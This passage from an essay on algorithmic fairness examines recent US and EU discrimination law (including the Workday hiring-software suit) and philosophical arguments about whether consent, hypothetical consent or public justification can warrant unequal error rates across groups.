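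- **Federally funded programmes:** In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. Private plaintiffs had been unable to enforce such rules since a Supreme Court decision in 2001.
- **Housing:** In January 2026 the housing department, HUD (2026), proposed removing its disparate impact rules and leaving the question to the courts. The Supreme Court had accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.
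- **Credit:** The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test", its name for disparate impact, from its lending rules with effect from 21 July 2026, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports. The bureau had never before taken the position that the lending statute excludes these claims, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change.
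- **Employment:** The EEOC had already stopped bringing disparate impact cases before the June 2026 opinion, according to The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC's Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional*.

On 21 July 2026 the EEOC also voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which employers summarise their workforce by race and sex. Its reasons, according to Bricker's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements*, include the burden on employers and a view that the reports may be unconstitutional. The law firm Seyfarth notes that Commissioner Kotagal defended collecting the data, arguing in part that employers need it to assess themselves.

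None of these actions repeals a statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the June opinion leaves private and state-law claims in place. Courts may also reject the opinion's reasoning, which relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision about voting rights. Burrows considers that case irrelevant because it concerned deliberate, race-based redistricting. She also denies that the law forces employers to favor any group, since they can keep any job-related requirement unless a less discriminatory alternative exists.

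The credit rule faces two lawsuits. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed the second on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Some states intend to continue enforcement. Fourteen attorneys general said in guidance issued in September that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

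An employer that stopped measuring disparities because the EEOC no longer sues over them would be taking a risk. A private plaintiff or a state could still find a disparity and require the employer to justify it.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known private suit of this kind is against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used the software. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports that some rejections came within hours. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its tools on employers' existing workforces and so reproduces their biases, which Workday disputes. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate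 impact claims proceed.

In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective action. In March 2026, according to HR Dive (2026), she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact. The age claim also avoids the Office of Legal Counsel's main objection, because the office's opinion expressly sets age aside. In June she ruled that California law could apply to applicants outside California (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). She also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment.

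More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the wider class action the plaintiffs requested in September. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", and says each customer chooses which features to switch on. It says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or no reply, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

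That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. The same outcomes would appear on both sides even if the features lowered older applicants' chances. A useful comparison would compare acceptance rates by age, with and without the features. But Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data from the case don't include it. Workday has also said that its tools are not trained to use or identify protected traits. Leaving age out of the records makes unequal treatment harder to prove, even if it was a sincere attempt to treat everyone alike.

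The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools have a disparate impact.

### Justification in Europe

European Union law defines indirect discrimination as a neutral rule or practice that puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage, unless its user can justify it objectively. Under this proportionality test, the user needs a legitimate aim, and the means must be appropriate and necessary. Intent is irrelevant. Once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the other side.

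A Bulgarian case from 2015, *CHEZ*, shows how demanding this can be. An electricity company had mounted meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere, supposedly to prevent tampering. The EU's Court of Justice told the national court to ask whether other measures would prevent tampering and, even if none would, whether the harm to residents was out of proportion to the aim. Unlike under the American test, the company has to show that no alternative would work as part of its justification, and a disparity can be unlawful even if the aim can't be achieved without it.

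A good justification is usually not enough to make direct discrimination lawful. In *Test-Achats* (2011), a Belgian consumer association challenged an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums if accurate statistics supported the difference. The Court of Justice struck down the exemption with effect from 21 December 2012, because it had no end date and so contradicted the law's aim of equal premiums.

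Suppose an insurer covers equal numbers of women and men, and claims cost it an average of €400 a year per woman and €600 per man. A single premium of €500 covers the total but overcharges women as a group and undercharges men. The ruling requires this departure from calibration, however good the insurer's data. But it doesn't require men and women to pay the same on average. The European Commission's guidelines after the ruling said that insurers could still charge more for powerful engines, even if men drive more of the cars that have them. Such a rule must pass the test for indirect discrimination.

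Two decisions in 2025 applied discrimination law to an algorithm that nobody had programmed to sort by sex. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness into who saw job advertisements on Facebook. The advertisements did not target either sex, but in France women made up 93% of the people who saw one for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw one for mechanics. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February that the delivery of such advertisements was discriminatory, and France's equality body reached the same conclusion in October. Neither body's decisions bind a company as a court judgment does, and Facebook's owner, Meta, rejected the French decision.

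Meta argued that its algorithms are meant to reach the people most interested in an advertisement, and compared this to a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine instead of a gardening one. Reaching interested people is a legitimate aim. But anyone can pick up a sports magazine, whereas a woman who would like to be a mechanic can't choose to see an advertisement that Facebook doesn't show her. If the algorithm learns what interests women from a labour market in which few of them are mechanics, it will help keep that market as it is.

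European law requires a company to justify such a gap even if the company never noticed it. But as Napolitano points out, the Facebook case was discovered only because an outside group investigated. Ethnic disparities are often harder to find because EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. A similar gap between ethnic groups could therefore last for years before anyone had the figures to challenge it.

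## Whether consent can make a disparity acceptable

An agency or firm whose tool makes more mistakes about some groups than others might defend it by saying that the people affected agreed to it. Consent normally has great moral force. A surgeon may operate on a patient who has agreed, but operating on someone who hadn't would be assault. If consent could justify unequal error rates in the same way, the people affected by the mistakes would have settled the trade-off themselves, and no official would have to defend it.

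### Kinds of consent

People can give actual consent in words or by what they do. In *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, the philosopher Cynthia Stark (2000) classes tacit consent, which others infer from conduct such as accepting a benefit, as a kind of actual consent. Hypothetical consent is what someone would agree to in circumstances that don't hold, such as being better informed or having no personal stake. Stark distinguishes this from an actual promise that depends on a future event, such as agreeing to give someone a lift to the airport if their car isn't repaired in time.

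What a person agrees to also matters. Someone who applies for a loan agrees to let the lender assess her, but it doesn't follow that she agrees to the lender wrongly rejecting creditworthy people in her group four times as often as those in another.

### A borrower and a claimant

Actual consent usually counts only if the person knows what she is agreeing to, has a real alternative, and can refuse without a heavy penalty. Suppose a lender uses the invented tool from earlier sections to reject applicants, and a woman in group A who would repay considers applying. To consent, she would need to know that the tool wrongly flags 40% of people like her, compared with 10% in group B. She will probably learn from the form only that an automated system assesses applications. She can try another lender, but that is a poor alternative if most lenders buy scores from the same supplier. She can also go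 without the loan, which may be a nuisance or may mean losing a job she needs a car to reach.

Her consent could matter in a market where several lenders published their error rates. If she then chose this lender for its low interest rate, she would have a weaker complaint about a wrongful refusal.

A welfare claimant's position is much worse, because only one agency pays the benefit, and if she refuses its checks she loses the money she needs for rent. Accepting the benefit shows that she needs it, but it is poor evidence that she tacitly consents to anything else. She would be no freer to avoid the 40% risk if she were told about it.

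European data protection law gives consent a formal role in such decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

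Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a lender may be able to rely on the contract, and a welfare agency on legislation, without asking for explicit consent. If an organisation does ask and the person agrees, her consent lifts the ban on automating the decision about her. Article 22 doesn't require that she see the error rates for her group before she consents, and it doesn't set rules for how errors should be distributed.

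The right to contest a decision can even widen a disparity. The invented tool wrongly flags 200 people in A and 80 in B. If a quarter of those in A contest their flags and win, 150 wrong flags remain, or 30% of A's blameless members. If three quarters of those in B do the same, 20 remain, or 2.5%. Each successful challenge corrects a mistake, but the false positive rate in A rises from four times B's rate to twelve times.

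The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to the digital rights group EDRi (2026), the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, also objected that it would make automated decisions easier. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they can't begin negotiations until the European Parliament settles its own position.

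### One rule for everybody

Even a claimant with full information and plenty of savings could consent only on her own behalf. That is enough for surgery, where the patient risks her own body, but not for an error distribution, because the agency can often lower one group's risk only by raising another's. In the earlier staffing example, moving staff from checking B's flags to checking A's prevents 50 wrong flags in A and adds 80 in B. Nobody in A can consent to those 80 on behalf of the people in B who will get them.

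If the agency required everyone's agreement, any member of A could block the original tool and any member of B could block the staffing change. Either could also refuse a return to caseworkers, whose mistakes would probably fall unevenly too. The agency has to do something in the meantime, so the outcome depends heavily on the default. If the original tool stays until everyone agrees to replace it, one person in B can keep A's false positive rate at 40% indefinitely. If the agency has to pay every claim unchecked until everyone agrees on a tool, people committing fraud have a strong reason to refuse.

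A vote avoids the deadlock, but the larger group wins. If the 500 blameless people in A and the 800 in B all voted for the lower risk to themselves, they would keep the original tool by 800 votes to 500. That might be a legitimate way to decide, but it wouldn't mean that the 500 had consented.

### What each group would prefer

Some computer scientists have looked for rules that every group has reason to prefer. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, define a group's benefit as the share of its members who get the good outcome. It can also be the share of deserving members who get it, such as defendants who would not reoffend and receive bail. Write B(g, m) for the benefit to group g under model m. They propose two tests:

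- **Preferred treatment:** B(g, g's own model) ≥ B(g, any other group's model), for every group g.
- **Preferred impact:** B(g, the proposed model) ≥ B(g, a model that gives all groups equal benefit), for every group g.

Both tests come from economics. Preferred treatment adapts the idea of an envy-free division, in which nobody would rather have someone else's share. Preferred impact adapts a bargaining problem in which two parties can share a gain if they agree, and otherwise get a fixed fallback. Zafar and colleagues make equality the fallback, so they have chosen the default before the imaginary bargaining starts.

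Ustun, Liu and Parkes apply a similar idea to accuracy in *Fairness without Harm* (2019). They use decoupled classifiers, which are separate models each trained on one group's data. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017) had explored this approach. Each model must make no more errors on its own group than a pooled model that ignores group membership would, and no more than any other group's model would.

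One example has two groups, here called P and Q, of 604 and 600 people. If the outcome is a disease, the symptoms that make it likely in P make it unlikely in Q, and vice versa. A pooled model can't fit both groups, so it fits P, which is slightly larger.

| Model | Errors in P | Errors in Q |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, ignoring group | 33% | 67% |
| Pooled, with equal accuracy required | 50% | 50% |
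| Separate model for each group | 33% | 33% |

Separate models are as good as any other option for P and by far the best for Q. But a group can prefer a model that is worse for some of its members. Q's own model reverses every diagnosis that the pooled model made in Q, so it corrects 400 errors but misdiagnoses all 200 people the pooled model got right. Ustun and colleagues promise only that a majority in each group would prefer its model. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) makes the general criticism that group guarantees protect the "average" member and can permit blatant unfairness to large subgroups.

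Ustun and colleagues tried to limit this problem by checking combinations of attributes, such as sex and age together, and separating groups only where it seemed to help. On five real data sets, their main method produced no statistically significant violation of either requirement in new cases. In the sleep apnoea data, accuracy for one group rose by 30.8 percentage points. The gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank in three data sets and grew in two, so a group can have reason to accept a change that increases a disparity.

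The results are less reassuring for small groups. The method assumes that a group prefers its own model unless the test data show otherwise, and small groups seldom have enough data to overturn that assumption. In the researchers' formula, the number of people needed for a guarantee rises with the inverse square of the advantage, so guaranteeing a 2-point advantage takes 25 times as many people as guaranteeing a 10-point one. Separate models also don't always help. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) reports that models separated by sex or age did not outperform the pooled model on HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images.

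Improving accuracy for one patient needn't take anything from another, but giving one patient a place on a programme leaves fewer places for others. Suppose a hospital has 100 places, and 100 people from each group apply. Its separate models select 70 from P and 30 from Q. P's model would have selected only 20 from Q, and Q's model only 60 from P, so the allocation passes the preferred treatment test. Members of Q can still object that an equal split would give them 50 places. The preferred impact test addresses this objection by requiring that each group get at least as many places as it would under an equal split. With only 100 places, both groups must then get exactly 50, so the test becomes the equality requirement it was supposed to relax.

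Group preferences can identify improvements that every group should welcome, but they can't settle a forced trade-off between groups. People also don't always want accurate predictions. A patient wants an accurate diagnosis, but a loan applicant wants the loan whether or not she will repay it. Ustun and colleagues recommend their preference-based approach for fields like medicine and think equality suits hiring and sentencing better.

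The researchers in these studies assume what people in each group want and calculate what they would choose, without asking them, so the result is a form of hypothetical consent. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) trains separate models without any record of group membership, so people might not even know which group's preference is supposed to include theirs.

### Choosing without knowing one's group

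The best-known form of hypothetical consent is John Rawls's original position, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own talents or place in it, a condition Rawls called a "veil of ignorance." The economist John Harsanyi had earlier imagined a chooser with an equal chance of being anyone. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) applies the idea to automated decisions and argues that people's welfare and the risks they face matter as well as equality.

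The veil of ignorance seems well suited to judging how errors are distributed, since a person who doesn't know her group can't favour it. The table shows how the agency's two options look from behind the veil, if she knows she is blameless and every wrong flag does equal harm.

| Wrongly flagged | Keep the original tool | Move staff to A's flags |
|---|---|---|
| Blameless people in A | 200 / 500 = 40% | 150 / 500 = 30% |
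| Blameless people in B | 80 / 800 = 10% | 160 / 800 = 20% |
| All blameless people | 280 / 1,300 = 21.5% | 310 / 1,300 = 23.8% |

Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being any of the 1,300 people, so she minimises the average harm and keeps the original tool. Rawls's chooser doesn't know the odds of belonging to either group. She considers the worst position she might end up in and moves the staff, because that lowers the worst rate from 40% to 30%. Rawls meant his reasoning for a society's basic institutions, so applying it to one agency's tool is a loose adaptation.

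Both choosers are impartial, but they still disagree. Anyone who uses the veil has to decide how much the chooser knows about the odds and how cautious she is, and those decisions largely determine the answer. Some of Rawls's critics thought that only cautious people, not natural gamblers, would choose his principles. The dispute over how much priority to give the worst-off group has become a dispute over how to describe the imaginary chooser.

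Evidence could lead the two choosers to agree in some cases. If a wrong flag does twice as much harm in A as in B, the original tool does 480 units of harm and the staffing change does 460, so Harsanyi's chooser would move the staff too. But the answer also depends on treating groups as the positions people might occupy. If the positions are individual lives, the worst is that of someone wrongly flagged. That position exists under both options, so a chooser who looked only at the worst life would have no reason to prefer either.

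The veil also gives little support to equality for its own sake. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, Liang and Lu (2024) ask whether someone behind the veil could choose the usual fairness criteria, and conclude that applying those criteria and choosing from behind the veil are fundamentally different approaches. In the invented example, a chooser who cares only about her own prospects gains nothing from closing the gap by raising B's rate to 40%, because her risk would rise if she turned out to be in B and stay the same if she turned out to be in A.

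### What an imaginary agreement can justify

Suppose everyone accepted Rawls's version and the agency moved its staff. The agency could tell a blameless woman in B whose benefits had just stopped that she would have agreed to the change if she hadn't known her group. She might reply that she does know her group and never agreed.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended that reply in *The Original Position* (1973). He writes that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". He imagines a poker game in which the players find, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is a card short. One player wants to abandon the hand, and another refuses because he is about to win. The fact that the second player would have agreed beforehand to a rule for abandoning such hands doesn't bind him to it. At most, it draws attention to a separate argument, that abandoning the hand is fair.

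Dworkin also imagines that he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before learning on Tuesday that it was valuable. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Selling on Monday would have been in what he calls his antecedent interest, because it was a good bet given what he knew then, but selling at that price is no longer in his interest now that he knows more. The veil relies on antecedent interest in the same way, because the woman in B would have to accept a bargain that looked good only to someone who didn't know what she knows.

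The hospital chooses group Q's model before anyone knows which 200 patients in Q it will misdiagnose, so the patients' ignorance is real, not imagined. At that point, every patient in Q has good reason to want the model that is right two times in three. That still isn't consent, but it is a better justification than the woman in B receives.

Rawls did not claim that his imaginary agreement bound anyone. He thought it should interest us because it describes conditions that "we do in fact accept", a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*. Most people already think that belonging to B is a bad reason for preferring a rule that favours B, and reasoning behind the veil helps them see what follows from that belief.

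Stark also defends hypothetical consent within limits. If someone weeds her garden unasked, the fact that she would have agreed to pay him $25 doesn't entitle him to the money. But she thinks hypothetical consent can show that a political principle is justified, though not that people must obey it or that the state may enforce it. On her account, only actual consent licenses coercion. Stopping a benefit exercises power over the claimant, so even a sound argument from behind the veil would show only that the agency's rule was a good one. The agency's authority to impose the rule would have to come from somewhere else.

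*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) raises a further difficulty using the case of an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. She would consent because she wants to live and cares about people and projects in her life. Those reasons seem enough to justify the transfusion, so her hypothetical consent appears to add nothing. Enoch accepts that it can be evidence of such reasons, but thinks it sometimes does more. He distinguishes two things that people value in controlling their own lives. Sovereignty is having the final say, and nonalienation is, roughly, having what happens to you fit your own deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can't give the patient sovereignty, but it can help with nonalienation.

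This helps explain why the woman in B might reasonably accept one appeal to hypothetical consent and reject another. If she has long believed that the people at greatest risk should get help first, the staffing change reflects her own values even though it has left her worse off. If she doesn't believe this, an imaginary chooser's caution gives her no reason to feel differently.

### Consultation without a veto

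An agency can find out what claimants believe by asking them. Many consultations, such as Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients, let people object without giving them a veto. Withholding the veto avoids the deadlock that universal consent would produce, but it means the agency can't treat taking part as agreement.

Consultation can still change the decision. The staffing change discussed earlier is worthwhile only if a wrong flag in A counts at least 1.6 times as much as one in B. Claimants know things that help estimate that ratio, such as who has savings and how quickly landlords start eviction. They may also suggest an option the managers missed, such as continuing to pay benefits during an investigation, so that a wrong flag takes up a claimant's afternoon but doesn't leave her unable to pay rent.

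It also tests claims about hypothetical consent. If the agency says that informed claimants would accept its rule, but most of the claimants it informs reject it, the agency needs to explain the discrepancy. Those who reject the rule may be protecting their own group's advantage, which the veil would rightly discount. But claimants in both groups may be objecting to something the agency overlooked, and the agency can't tell which explanation is right without hearing their reasons.

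An agency can easily stage a consultation for show. The people who attend may not resemble those the tool wrongly flags, many of whom don't know it made a mistake. The agency can also ask for views after it has signed the software contract. Staging a consultation for show is harder if the agency consults people before signing, shows them the error rates for each option and publishes a reply to their objections. If it then overrules the woman in B, it still can't claim her consent, and it owes her a reason she could not reasonably reject.

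## Justifying a disparity to the public

The woman in group B whose benefits stopped never agreed to the agency's staffing change, but the agency can still try to give her a reason for it. Philosophers who write about "public reason" ask what kind of reason would be good enough. They start from the fact that sensible people disagree about religion and morality but still have to live under the same rules. If a rule makes sense only to people of one faith, everyone else is subject to their will. In *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, Barrett and Schmidt set out the resulting principle that the state may act only if it can justify the action to all reasonable people.

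This requirement is easier to meet than consent. To block a rule, a claimant needs an objection that a reasonable person could hold, not just a refusal to agree. If she only wants her own group to be flagged less, the agency can go ahead. But if the agency's reason for the rule is that people in B matter less, it has failed to justify the rule, even if most voters agree with that reason.

### Reasons that everyone could accept

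The computer scientist Reuben Binns applied public reason to algorithms in 2018. He calls an organisation accountable for a decision if it has to justify the decision to the person affected, and may face a sanction if she finds the justification inadequate. This definition doesn't settle which justifications she should accept. Suppose a bank's tool refuses her a loan, and the bank says the tool has predicted well in the past. She might doubt that a pattern among other borrowers is good evidence about her. Or she might accept the prediction and still think it unfair to judge her by what other people did. Binns argues that anyone who uses such a tool takes a position on both questions, the first about knowledge and the second about morality, and that reasonable people can disagree about either.

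Binns wants the bank to appeal to standards that both it and the applicant could accept, which Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, summarises as values that nobody can reasonably reject. Accountability would be a formality if the bank's own standards decided the matter, while using the applicant's would let anyone with unusual standards block even a careful and accurate tool.

The same standards limit what a decision subject can complain about. A tenant whose religion used to get him preferential treatment from landlords has no complaint when a new scoring tool ignores it, because his religion was never a reason that other tenants could accept. The standards also make it harder for organisations to justify decisions made with opaque models. A bank that can say only that its neural network produced the score may not have justified its decision at all.

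Binns argues that a system's owner should have to give reasons for it even though discrimination law already reflects some shared values. He says that legislators can't foresee how every system will develop, and that having to state a system's goals and limits makes its owner think about them. The American constitutional test described earlier supports his argument, since an agency can pass the test without explaining why it kept a tool with a known disparity.

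Public reason is more useful for excluding bad reasons than for choosing between good ones. In the staffing example, the agency could keep the original tool because it makes the fewest wrong flags, or move staff because that lowers the highest risk. A reasonable person could accept either reason, and both are based on values that most people share. Binns expects citizens to work out the common principles by discussing them as equals, and doesn't claim to know what they would decide.

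Critics also object that shared principles aren't neutral. In a society where nearly everybody assumes that wives will soon stop working, a lender could ignore a wife's income and hear few complaints, even from wives. The agreement would make the discrimination harder to see. On this view, each generation has to audit its moral assumptions as well as the algorithms it builds on them. Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, gives a historical reason to doubt shared principles. She argues that social power biases people's moral principles, and that traditional philosophical arguments against American slavery, including the Golden Rule, were largely ineffective.

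A defender of public reason can answer that the test is what reasonable people could accept, not what most people do accept, so wives could reasonably have rejected the lender's rule even if few did. That answer is good in theory, but in practice someone has to judge which objections are reasonable, and that person grew up with the same assumptions as everyone else.

### When the critics have to justify themselves

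Binns puts the burden of justification on whoever uses the tool, and Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025), in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, put a similar burden on its critics. They argue that a regulator, ethics committee or campaigner who calls an algorithm biased both describes it and implies a moral demand that someone improve it, compensate its victims or restrict its use. If the speaker uses power or social pressure to get compliance, the demand must be one that nobody could reasonably reject. Otherwise it is authoritarian, because it asks people to comply just because the speaker insists.

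The requirement applies to a protester who corners a chief executive in a restaurant and harangues her about her company's tool. It doesn't apply to a philosophy seminar, or to the executive herself if she decides that the tool is too biased to use.

Muralidharan and colleagues think most published definitions of bias fail this test. One definition used in health care, for example, counts an algorithm as biased if it compounds existing inequities. They say such definitions assume that anyone who adds to an unjust situation acts wrongly and that equality is valuable in itself, which the levelling-down objection gives people some reason to doubt.

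The main example is a tool that screens people with diabetes for an eye disease serious enough to need a specialist. Trained human graders catch 90% of cases among those who attend. The tool catches 97% in an ethnic group called M and 100% in everyone else. If there were 1,000 cases in M and 1,000 outside it, the graders would miss 100 in each group, while the tool would miss 30 in M and none outside it. Both groups are better off with the tool, but it introduces a gap between them.

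In a variant, the tool catches only 89% of cases in M, so it misses 110, 10 more than the graders do. The table shows how using each tool on everyone fares under several views of justice.

| View of justice | 97% in M, 100% in others | 89% in M, 100% in others |
|---|---|---|
| Strong egalitarian: inequality is always wrong overall | Wrong to use | Wrong to use |
| Moderate egalitarian: inequality is always one thing wrong | Partly wrong, though the benefits may outweigh it | Partly wrong |
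| Prioritarian: benefits matter more for the worse-off | The gap may be justified, because M gains too | Wrong, because M does worse than before |
| Sufficientarian: everyone should have enough | Nothing wrong, if 97% is enough | Wrong, because M's care falls below the accepted standard |
| Classical liberal: people are owed a decent minimum | Nothing wrong | Wrong, for a similar reason |
| Libertarian: only force, theft and deception make a distribution unjust | Nothing wrong | Wrong, because doctors deceive patients who expect standard care |

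Utilitarians, who want the greatest total benefit, also object to using the 89% tool on everyone, because the clinic would catch 10 more cases if it kept human graders for M and used the tool for other patients. A critic may publicly call the 89% tool biased because it is objectionable under every view, but may not say the same of the 97% tool, which is unobjectionable under at least three reasonable views.

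The clinic's best response to the 89% tool leaves M at 90% and everyone else at 100%. This 10-point gap is more than three times the one the 97% tool produced, but the account gives no grounds for objecting to it, because M now gets standard care. In effect, the account sets a minimum standard of care but no limit on the gap above it. The minimum also depends on current practice. If graders improved until they caught 98% of cases, the 97% tool would fall below standard without having changed. And if doctors had treated M badly for so long that everyone expected it, a minimum based on their practice would be too low.

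### Adding to an injustice

In a further version of the eye-screening case, members of M make up at least 20% of people with diabetes but only 7.3% of those whom the clinic refers to specialists. Discrimination has pushed many of them into insecure work, so they can't take time off for screening. It has also left them less informed about preventive care. When the clinic adopts the 97% tool, more members of M get help, but the disparity grows because M's share of referrals falls to 7.1%. If the graders had referred 1,000 patients, 73 of them from M, the tool would refer about 79 from M and 1,030 others.

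Muralidharan and colleagues don't think a critic may call the tool biased here either, even if the resulting distribution is unjust. People often add to an injustice without doing anything wrong. Taylor Swift may widen unjust inequalities by selling concert tickets, but it seems absurd to say she shouldn't sell them. Likewise, a reasonable person could think that workplace discrimination is a problem for a ministry or a charity to address, not a clinic with a diagnostic tool.

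The definition in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* therefore has three conditions. An algorithm is biased against a group if and only if:

- it is less accurate for that group than for others;
- using it violates distributive justice even by the most permissive reasonable standard;
- nobody could reasonably deny that its users caused this violation by shirking their responsibilities.

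The invented welfare tool meets the first condition, since it classifies 60% of A's members correctly and 84% of B's. Whether it meets the others depends on what happens to the people it flags. If wrongly flagged people lose their rent money, they fall below any plausible minimum, and managers who never looked for an alternative have probably shirked their responsibilities. If the agency keeps paying people while it investigates, those wrongly flagged spend an afternoon on paperwork. A critic then probably couldn't call the tool biased, although its error rates would be just as unequal.

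### Who counts as reasonable

Muralidharan and colleagues argue that including libertarians among reasonable people still leaves room for complaints of bias, even though libertarians permit a great deal. A lender whose tool rejects a Black applicant and accepts a white one with the same risk profile, for example, has used no force or deception. But they point out that libertarian theories are mainly about what the state may punish. A libertarian can think that such discrimination is wrong and that the right response is social pressure, such as calling the tool biased, instead of law. A libertarian who thinks the lender does nothing wrong would have to show that the rejected applicant suffers neither harm nor disrespect, or that these don't matter. Muralidharan and colleagues doubt that anyone can show this, so they don't count that view as reasonable.

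Their account depends heavily on a strict standard for reasonable disagreement. Two people disagree reasonably only if both are rational and morally motivated, their evidence is equally good, and they would still disagree if they reasoned flawlessly. This standard keeps the requirement from blocking every law that somebody dislikes. For instance, they think some vaccine mandates meet the requirement, because any reasonable view of personal freedom allows a ban on drunk driving, and going unvaccinated in a pandemic like COVID-19 puts others at more risk than drunk driving does.

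But their evidence for that comparison is weak. They note that about 1% of recorded American COVID cases were fatal, while drunk drivers killed about two people outside their own vehicles for every 10,000 drivers. The 1% is the risk that an infected person dies, not the risk that an unvaccinated person kills someone else. Mandates may still be justified, but a careful reader with the same evidence could reject this argument for them. If it is this hard to tell when a disagreement comes from a mistake, people applying the test to algorithms will be tempted to decide that their opponents made it.

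Letting the least demanding reasonable view win has a bigger problem. Muralidharan and colleagues defend this rule on the grounds that someone who imposes a disputed demand is pushing other people around. But a welfare agency also pushes people around when it stops their benefits. If a campaigner for group A needs a justification that no reasonable libertarian could reject, the agency would seem to need one that no reasonable egalitarian could reject, and it may not have one for error rates of 40% and 10%. If both had to meet this requirement, the agency could not use the tool and the campaigner might not be allowed to call it biased, but requiring it only of the campaigner favours whoever already has the power to make decisions. The account is more convincing for a clinic that offers a voluntary eye test.

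Garofalo writes in *How to Not Go All-In on Public Justification* that many philosophers find public justification too demanding as an absolute requirement and treat it as one reason among others. Garofalo defends a position in between, arguing that there are separate reasons to build the requirement into institutions. If public justification is only one reason among others, a campaigner could be right to make a disputed demand when the harm to group A is grave. She could also report the two error rates and ask the agency to defend them, which few reasonable views of government would rule out.

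### Justification as a political contest

Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, wants officials to answer that kind of question in public. She objects that Binns's approach makes citizens passive, because it asks what idealised people would accept instead of letting actual people argue. She thinks officials may defend a system with controversial reasons, even ones that appeal mainly to their own party. They must then face questions, debate and possible sanctions, and that process decides whether the public accepts the justification.

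Pamuk argues that the explanations computer scientists usually offer don't give citizens this power. A counterfactual explanation identifies what would have changed a decision. If a child-protection tool rated a family as high-risk, the parents might learn that moving house or getting mental health treatment would have lowered the rating. Acting on this could help them keep their child, but Pamuk concludes that it is "still subjection" because they would have to rearrange their lives to suit a system they can't question.

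Publishing technical details has a different drawback, since hardly anyone can use them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials released much of the data behind a child-welfare screening tool and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool discriminates. According to Pamuk, the officials never explained their goals or the trade-offs they had made in a public forum, so the argument stayed among experts.

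Other writers also distinguish justifying a decision from explaining how a model reached it. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that people who want to contest a decision need to understand why it is correct, and that this matters more than transparency. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) concludes that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it, because a justification needs only good reasons for the decision, not the reasons that produced it. This seems to ask too little of the people who choose the model. As with CarCorp's cut-off, a good argument found afterwards gives no assurance about their next choice. Pamuk asks officials to state the purposes and choices that shaped the system, so the public can hold them to these.

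### Britain's A-level grades

Pamuk's clearest example is the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020, after the pandemic led to the cancellation of their A-level exams, which universities use to select students. The algorithm used fixed rules, not machine learning, to combine each school's past grade distribution, each student's rank within the school, and earlier exam results. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had the biggest reductions.

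In a simplified version, suppose 20 students take mathematics at a school where, in earlier years, nobody got an A and a tenth of students got a B. The two top-ranked students get a B, and nobody gets an A. If one of them is the best mathematician the school has ever had, she still gets a B, because her work can't move her above first place.

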